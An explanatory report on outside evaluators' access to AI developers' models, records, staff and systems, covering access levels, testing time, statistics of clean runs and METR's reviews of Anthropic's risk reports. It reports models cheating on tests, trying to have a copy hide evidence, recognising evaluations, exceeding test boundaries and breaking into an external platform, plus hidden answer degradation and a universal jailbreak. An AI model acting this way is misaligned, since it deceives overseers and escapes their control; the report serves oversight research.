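# Third-party evaluators' access to AI developers' data: terms, incentives and effects

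## Evaluators, developers and the information between them

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), an organisation outside the company that built a model tests the model or reviews claims about its safety. Companies that train and release advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Evaluators try to find out what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted without instruction, and whether its safeguards would hold. For example, they may test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of what evaluators need belongs to the developers, which have so far largely decided for themselves how much to show, to whom and on what conditions.

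OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. Evaluators can often run a test with access only to the model, but for an assessment they may also need access to the company's records and staff.

### Who evaluates

Developers test their own models and also hire contractors to test them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls these first-party and second-party evaluation and distinguishes both from third-party evaluation. According to the report, third parties offer scale, since thousands of people are willing to look for faults, and a wider mix of backgrounds than a company's staff can. The report also describes them as independent, meaning that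 they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

Organisations that test OpenAI's unreleased models do not meet that last condition to the letter, because they sign contracts with OpenAI and, unless they decline, take its money. Common usage is looser. It counts any outside organisation that forms its own judgement as a third party, and the practical difference from a contractor then lies in who picks the methods and who controls the findings. The main evaluators are these:

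- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps. By METR's own account it wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce has agreed to look for gaps in the tests by which OpenAI checks that its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
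- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, measures what models know about dangerous biology, for instance with its Virology Capabilities Test.
- Irregular is a security company that published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many prompts.
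- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, works with developers under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes.

### What developers hold

An evaluator who wants to influence a release needs access to the model beforehand. OpenAI reported in a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) and later the versions it was considering for launch. Some evaluators also receive a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, however harmful, so that they can test capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

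Developers also hold the results of their own tests, including scores and raw transcripts. Outsiders can use the transcripts to check whether a score means what it appears to mean. A related record is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. For example, Apollo Research set up a situation in which GPT-5.5 had a motive to underperform deliberately, because high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of samples, its chain of thought showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

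Other developer data concern the company as much as the model. Logs record what models did inside the company. For example, OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. Internal documents include source code, descriptions of training data and the reasoning behind a decision to release. Much other information is known only to staff, such as why a team changed a training run halfway through, and evaluators can get it only by talking to them.

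### A typical engagement before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how an engagement usually proceeds and includes excerpts from the contracts. METR (2026) followed the same process in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June.

The developer decides whether to commission outside testing of a model and whom to ask. It also sets the terms of the non-disclosure agreement that the two sides then sign. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, confidential information covers the company's unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, and it states that no payment depends on the result. Economists call an arrangement "issuer-pays" when the party being examined chooses and pays the examiner.

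The developer then decides what access to give. By default, OpenAI provides the version it intends to release, and it grants more, such as a helpful-only model, when it thinks the evaluation requires it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a version that OpenAI called "railfree", both through an API (a connection that lets one program query another). It also received the raw chain of thought, a technical guide for assessors and written answers to a questionnaire on risk. The evaluator has to keep all this from leaking. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

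During testing, the evaluator normally applies its own methods. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made this measurement unreliable. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, when it discarded them. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's figures.

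OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

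The evaluator's findings often reach the public as a short summary in the system card, the document that a developer issues with a new model, and sometimes as a longer report from the evaluator. The developer writes the system card and decides whether to release the model, with the evaluator's findings as one consideration among others.

### Why developers grant access, and what they fear

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the fullest account of the reasons for third-party evaluation, and it distinguishes three purposes. One is confirmation, in which outsiders check work the developer has already done by rerunning its tests, examining whether those tests measure the right thing, or tracing the argument from the results to the decision to release. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It had retrained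 the model to behave as badly as possible to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods over several weeks and changed the procedure in response.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean checking a safety claim again with different methods. Evaluators run their own tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal would, and the claim becomes more credible when independent methods agree. Finally, supplementation fills gaps in the developer's own expertise. OpenAI invited biologists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how far a novice could get with it. This purpose resembles contract work because the experts mainly extend the developer's testing rather than check its claims.

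All three describe what evaluation does for a developer. Public accountability is a different aim, and it gets little attention in the Forum's text, which recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary. Bommasani and colleagues point out two other motives for developers. Verified good practice may reduce a company's liability, and once safety measures are public and verified, a company that falls short of its rivals will attract scrutiny.

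The concern developers raise most openly is leaks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes that no sensitive information got out.

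Outside evaluation can also delay a launch. The Frontier Model Forum notes that thorough replication takes substantial time and computing resources. A developer with a launch date therefore has reason to keep the testing period short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get little time, limited access and limited information. The short time is consistent with this incentive but does not show that developers are acting on it.

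Evidence of legal exposure is mostly indirect. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator's notes on such incidents could become evidence in a similar case. The tests can also cause problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test.

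Developers also have reason to worry about bad publicity. METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the reason given was trade secrets. The same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, so an outsider who learns of a deletion will find it hard to tell whether it protected a trade secret or the company's reputation.

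### Some terms from economics

Information asymmetry means that one party knows more than another about something that matters to both. OpenAI knows how its models have behaved inside the company, METR knows the part that OpenAI told it, and the public knows what both have published. If an evaluator is not allowed to publish what it learns, only the evaluator becomes better informed.

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose job is to judge impartially could gain or lose from the verdict. Payment can create a conflict, and even an unpaid evaluator has one if it hopes to be invited to test the next model. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, and it has committed to disclosing any conflicts it cannot remove.

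A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published evaluation comes close, because regulators, customers and rival developers can all read it for free. A confidential report held by a developer is not a public good, since the developer can stop others from reading it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them cannot collect from everyone who benefits. Donors cover most of METR's costs, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million raised over six months.

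Free-riding means benefiting in this way without sharing the burden. When some developers spend staff time on outside evaluations and accept the exposure, the public grows more confident in the whole industry. A rival that gives evaluators no access benefits from that confidence too. An evaluator can also free-ride by using data that others produced and contributing nothing in return.

### From 2023 to 2026

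Outside testing of this kind began informally. In early 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That December the team became a separate organisation, METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with developers as informal pilots and states that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

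In 2024 critics complained that the leading developers hardly used outside evaluators before releasing a model, and that METR, which many people took to be close to the companies, had apparently had no special access since the first half of 2023. The dated list of reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is consistent with this, as it has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. Researchers who worked without an invitation complained that companies' terms of service often forbade safety testing. In March 2024 over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise that developers would not ban or sue people who tested their models in good faith.

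Testing arrangements became more regular from the summer of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August, and in November the institute and its British counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. METR lists three reports for the rest of 2024 and nine for 2025. Three of the nine cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen), which METR tested without the companies' involvement. All the reports METR marks as partnerships concern OpenAI or Anthropic.

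By late 2025, third-party evaluation had begun to widen from models to the companies that develop them. That October, METR published reviews of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In 2026, METR added only two model evaluations to its list, but it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and took part in three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor agents working inside their companies.

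In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and political pressure on developers rose. That October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses models during training. It linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

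## Levels of access to the model and what each can show

An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous capabilities can miss a capability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). The risk of each error depends largely on the access the developer gives. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing that access and proposed one based on published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on models whose parameters anyone can download. Their framework separates three dimensions: access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

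### Dimensions and levels of access

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, but cannot see the model's inner workings. Grey-box access gives them some access to those workings. For example, they may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text, or they may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They can also use its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect the result, and set their own objective for fine-tuning. The developer can give white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, because evaluators can work through an API while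 the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

Evaluators can receive minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. For test results, minimal disclosure may be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure adds methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure adds full reports and transcripts.

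The time evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests.

The framework combines these dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Charnock and colleagues match each level to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, an EU code that developers can sign. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not specify what each involves.

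| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with chain of thought, helpful-only versions, and safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
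| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

This mapping is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they caution that even state-of-the-art methods may not be enough to comply. It also depends heavily on what developers have done before. The researchers count fine-tuning and log-probabilities as state of the art because OpenAI has offered them in the past, and white-box access as beyond it because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. On this reading, the standard for "best practice" could fall if developers offered less access. The time requirement is firmer because the Code itself gives at least 20 business days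 as appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They accept that deeper access carries risks, such as log-probabilities revealing a model's size and architecture, or a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. They argue that non-disclosure agreements, restricted accounts and similar measures would contain these risks, but much of their evidence comes from practice in other industries.

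A developer can partly make up for a short test by giving deeper access, because log-probabilities let evaluators make a precise estimate from fewer samples. But depth of access, time and information cannot fully replace one another. Black-box tests are poor at finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), even if the evaluators know everything about the training data. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

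### Which error each step removes

When a model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator has good evidence that it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, deliberately held back or needed a better prompt. Most increases in access rule out one of these other explanations, so they mainly reduce the risk of missing a capability.

**Public interface.** Evaluators who use the public interface test the finished product with its safeguards in place, and usage limits may keep them from collecting enough data. They can show that the product is less dangerous than believed, for example if an attack that worked on an unprotected version fails against it. But they can easily miss what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

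**Chain of thought.** The model's written reasoning helps with both errors. It can reveal that a model refused or underperformed on purpose, which would otherwise look like inability, or that it cheated to reach a correct answer, which would otherwise look like skill. Evaluators can rely on this reasoning only to the extent that the model writes down its real reasons. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought, since such training could lead a model to hide its intentions.

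A **helpful-only model** does not refuse requests, so evaluators are less likely to miss a capability. Developers use such versions themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant planned and ran simulated covert influence campaigns more effectively than the earlier Opus 5. Such results can overstate the danger of the released product, so an evaluator who wants to judge both the model and its safeguards also needs the protected version.

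**Fine-tuning** can bring out abilities that prompts fail to elicit, so evaluators get fewer false negatives and a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. This matters most for models that users can fine-tune themselves. However, fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so a success afterwards shows what an attacker could train the model to do. An evaluator who treats it as an existing ability could overestimate the original model.

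**Model internals.** Access to activations and gradients helps evaluators find abilities or behaviour that don't show in the model's text. Evaluators can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the model's internal state to provoke behaviour that no prompt produced. In research on open models, these methods revealed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

Overestimates have other remedies too. Charnock and colleagues point to time and background information, which let evaluators repeat surprising tests and design better ones.

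### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs a model *n* times to see whether it will sabotage a task, and it never does. If the true rate of sabotage is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

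An evaluator who sees no sabotage in 300 runs can exclude rates above about 1%, and 30,000 clean runs exclude rates above about 0.01%. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases of sabotage in a million uses. Completing 30,000 runs in ten business days would require 3,000 a day, which is feasible for short questions but much harder for tasks that take a model hours. Log-probabilities can help with short answers, because the evaluator can see the chance of a bad answer without waiting for one to appear.

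The calculation fails if the runs depend on one another. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated ten times. If the model always behaves the same way on a given task, the repeats add no information, so the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and can exclude only rates above about 10%. If the repeats are only partly alike, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5.5%. An evaluator who has seen no sabotage cannot estimate *ρ* from the results and has to assume a value.

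The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. Attackers choose prompts deliberately, so a single jailbreak that works every time can make a low average rate irrelevant. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it doesn't recognise one show how it behaves elsewhere. When it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). Under that assumption, at the 52% rate that Apollo Research found for GPT-5.5, 300 clean runs would count as 144, and the bound would roughly double from 1% to 2%. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would help. The chain of thought gives only a rough estimate of *r*, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there.

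### What METR received in 2026

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, including the raw chain of thought and the "railfree" version, was black-box in this framework. METR did not state how long the testing lasted. When METR counted cheating as failure, the 95% confidence interval for its time-horizon estimate was 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR noted that its own prompts and task wording could have influenced how often the model cheated.

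METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy. METR was much more cautious about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends). Its tests had focused on capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

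METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. If OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But this reasoning depends on misbehaviour staying visible. METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it warned that future models might show less misbehaviour because they had learned to evade detection. It thought a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check for this, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

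METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, half the AL1 minimum, under an unpaid agreement. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

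METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic cited the outside testing as consistent with its own finding that the model was far from replacing its researchers. That is a narrower endorsement than a reader might infer from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which says in general terms that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

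Tests of a model can show how useful it might be to researchers, but less about how much a company's research has already sped up. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied that question over 11 weeks using internal data and staff interviews, and found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier.

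### What the government institutes receive

Accounts of joint work with developers partly show what CAISI and UK AISI receive under their agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, which screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. They also shared known vulnerabilities, content policies, details of how the safeguards worked and the scores the classifiers assigned. An evaluator with these scores can see how close an attack came to getting through and refine it, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal. The institutes are therefore less likely to mistake a weak safeguard for a strong one. Charnock and colleagues treat this access as an example of AL2.

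The time available was much shorter than AL2 would require. The blogger miclchen compiled published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model and some manual checks. The table below draws on that list and adds METR's figure for Opus 5.5.

| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
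| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
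| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

Many developers and evaluators do not disclose testing periods, so the disclosed periods may not be typical. Evaluators may also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 business days) before its release but tested it for three weeks.

Short access periods can prevent an evaluator from reaching a judgement. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. UK AISI had three working days with the same model. Its case shows that describing access by a single level can mislead, because an institute may have privileged knowledge of a developer's safeguards and still have too little time to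 use it.

### When safeguards look like inability

If a developer does not reveal when its safeguards are active, outsiders without special access also cannot tell whether a model was unable to do a task or a safeguard blocked it. Suppose an outsider sees a released model complete 20 of 100 research tasks. Its success rate is 20% if no safeguard interfered, but 80% if a hidden safeguard spoiled 75 of the attempts, because the model then succeeded in 20 of the remaining 25.

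This problem became public in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model has the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking skills. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it would degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, and that users would not be able to see this happening. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* listed debugging AI code and optimising neural networks among the affected tasks, and said the documentation did not mention the restriction. The passage in the system card contradicts that claim, although users still could not tell which answers Anthropic had degraded.

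Critics objected that the policy would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a research fellow who had worked on AI policy in the White House, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Safety evaluators use AI research tasks to estimate whether a model could speed up the development of its successors, so an outsider running such a test under the hidden policy could have underestimated that ability.

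METR, by contrast, could test before release. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, which it released alongside Fable 5, remained well below its human engineers, and it reported that METR's results were consistent with this conclusion. But METR's list of evaluation reports includes neither model, so outsiders could not use a METR report in place of the tests that the policy had made unreliable.

Anthropic apologised the evening after the launch and told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", Engadget reported. It kept the restriction but made it visible, so users who ask for help with building advanced models are now told that Fable 5 has refused or that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 will answer. Outsiders can therefore discard the affected runs instead of counting them as failures, but they still cannot measure what Fable 5 itself would have done.

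Safeguards also catch harmless requests. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch. Other models raise similar difficulties for outside testers. OpenAI has added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's activations and can stop an answer while the model is generating it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. A test of its hacking skills through the public interface would therefore mostly measure the older model. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, which would let some outsiders test Opus 5.5 itself, but only with Anthropic's approval.

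## Access to internal records, staff and systems

An evaluator can test a model thoroughly and still know little about how its developer uses it. Developers now let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train later models, and some of these agents have wide permissions inside the company. Whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving depends on the developer's monitoring, security and working habits, which evaluators cannot examine through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how evaluators can learn about these practices through three channels: documents, staff and infrastructure.

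### What each channel reveals and costs

Incident reports and the full versions of partly published reports are useful to evaluators, as are logs and records of release decisions. Evaluators can use these documents to decide whom to interview and what to test, and to check whether the evidence supports a published claim. For example, they can check whether a developer tested its safeguards against only weak attacks. But the developer wrote these documents, and even a correct figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal agents, but the monitors that read the chain of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face.

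Sharing documents takes staff time, because the developer has to remove personal data and unrelated material. It also increases the developer's legal risk. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

Evaluators can learn what staff know but have not formally documented by interviewing them, sending them questionnaires, watching demonstrations, attending meetings or reading internal messages. They can then compare what they learn with the official account. This takes some staff time, but the bigger drawback for the developer is losing control over what evaluators learn. An employee may mention an unrelated commercial plan or a worry never raised with management. Staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to a channel that evaluators cannot see, so these sources can be biased too.

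Evaluators with access to infrastructure can work with the developer's monitoring systems, training environments and sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain an agent). They can test a safeguard from end to end and find faults that arise only when two systems interact. Documents and interviews would not reveal a fault that the developer has not noticed. This kind of access is also the most demanding for the developer, because evaluators see valuable methods, their tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and engineers have to set up and supervise the access.

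Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access is safer on the developer's premises than over the internet, where attackers could steal an evaluator's credentials. On site, the developer can issue its own laptops, log activity and restrict what leaves the building. However, visitors may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment. They think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, and point out that the Hugging Face incident caused OpenAI "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the incident, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement.

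### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has the longest experience with documents and written questions. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk that its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The first of these reviews was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions would hide from the public.

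According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the exchange over Claude Opus 4.6 went further. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included five passages the company meant to withhold from the public. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review. The team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel, and it asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

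The five hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and METR thought that publishing them would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. The answers mattered more, leading METR to drop three minor criticisms and downgrade a more serious one about an automated scan Anthropic had run to find training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared further results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments. That added some uncertainty, but Anthropic's staff had checked those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest.

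A developer's answer could also raise new doubts. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and it told METR, but not readers of the public report, that the experiments had methodological problems. The model had probably done worse than reported, so METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but it also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

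METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It remained uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did so and how this changed its behaviour. METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR removed two significant and six minor criticisms from a second version of its review.

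METR's next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace entry-level researchers at Anthropic. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion.

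Anthropic had shared the survey questions with METR, which found several faults in them. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

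Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that, after reflection, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. An outsider with only the published text could not have found this error.

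METR found gaps in the reasoning as well. It pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for instance if it did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report: its own evaluation results, and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's private material helped but was not enough. This limits what the review can offer for later models, because a model assessed before release or kept for internal use has no record of public use. Its developer has to rely on the kind of internal evidence that METR found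 inadequate.

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that anticipated corrections to it. For the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR removed two criticisms, including the one about the miscount, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. The central finding stayed the same, because a correct count did not make the survey more informative. METR had started work on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

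Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated R&D at "low", though the blogger thought it was less confident in that rating than before. Another blogger, thezvi (2026), noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so. METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October and one of the R&D section on 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report appeared. A thorough document review takes time, during which the developer's systems keep changing.

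### Four developers and one questionnaire

An evaluator who reviews only one company's report cannot tell how that company compares with its rivals. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

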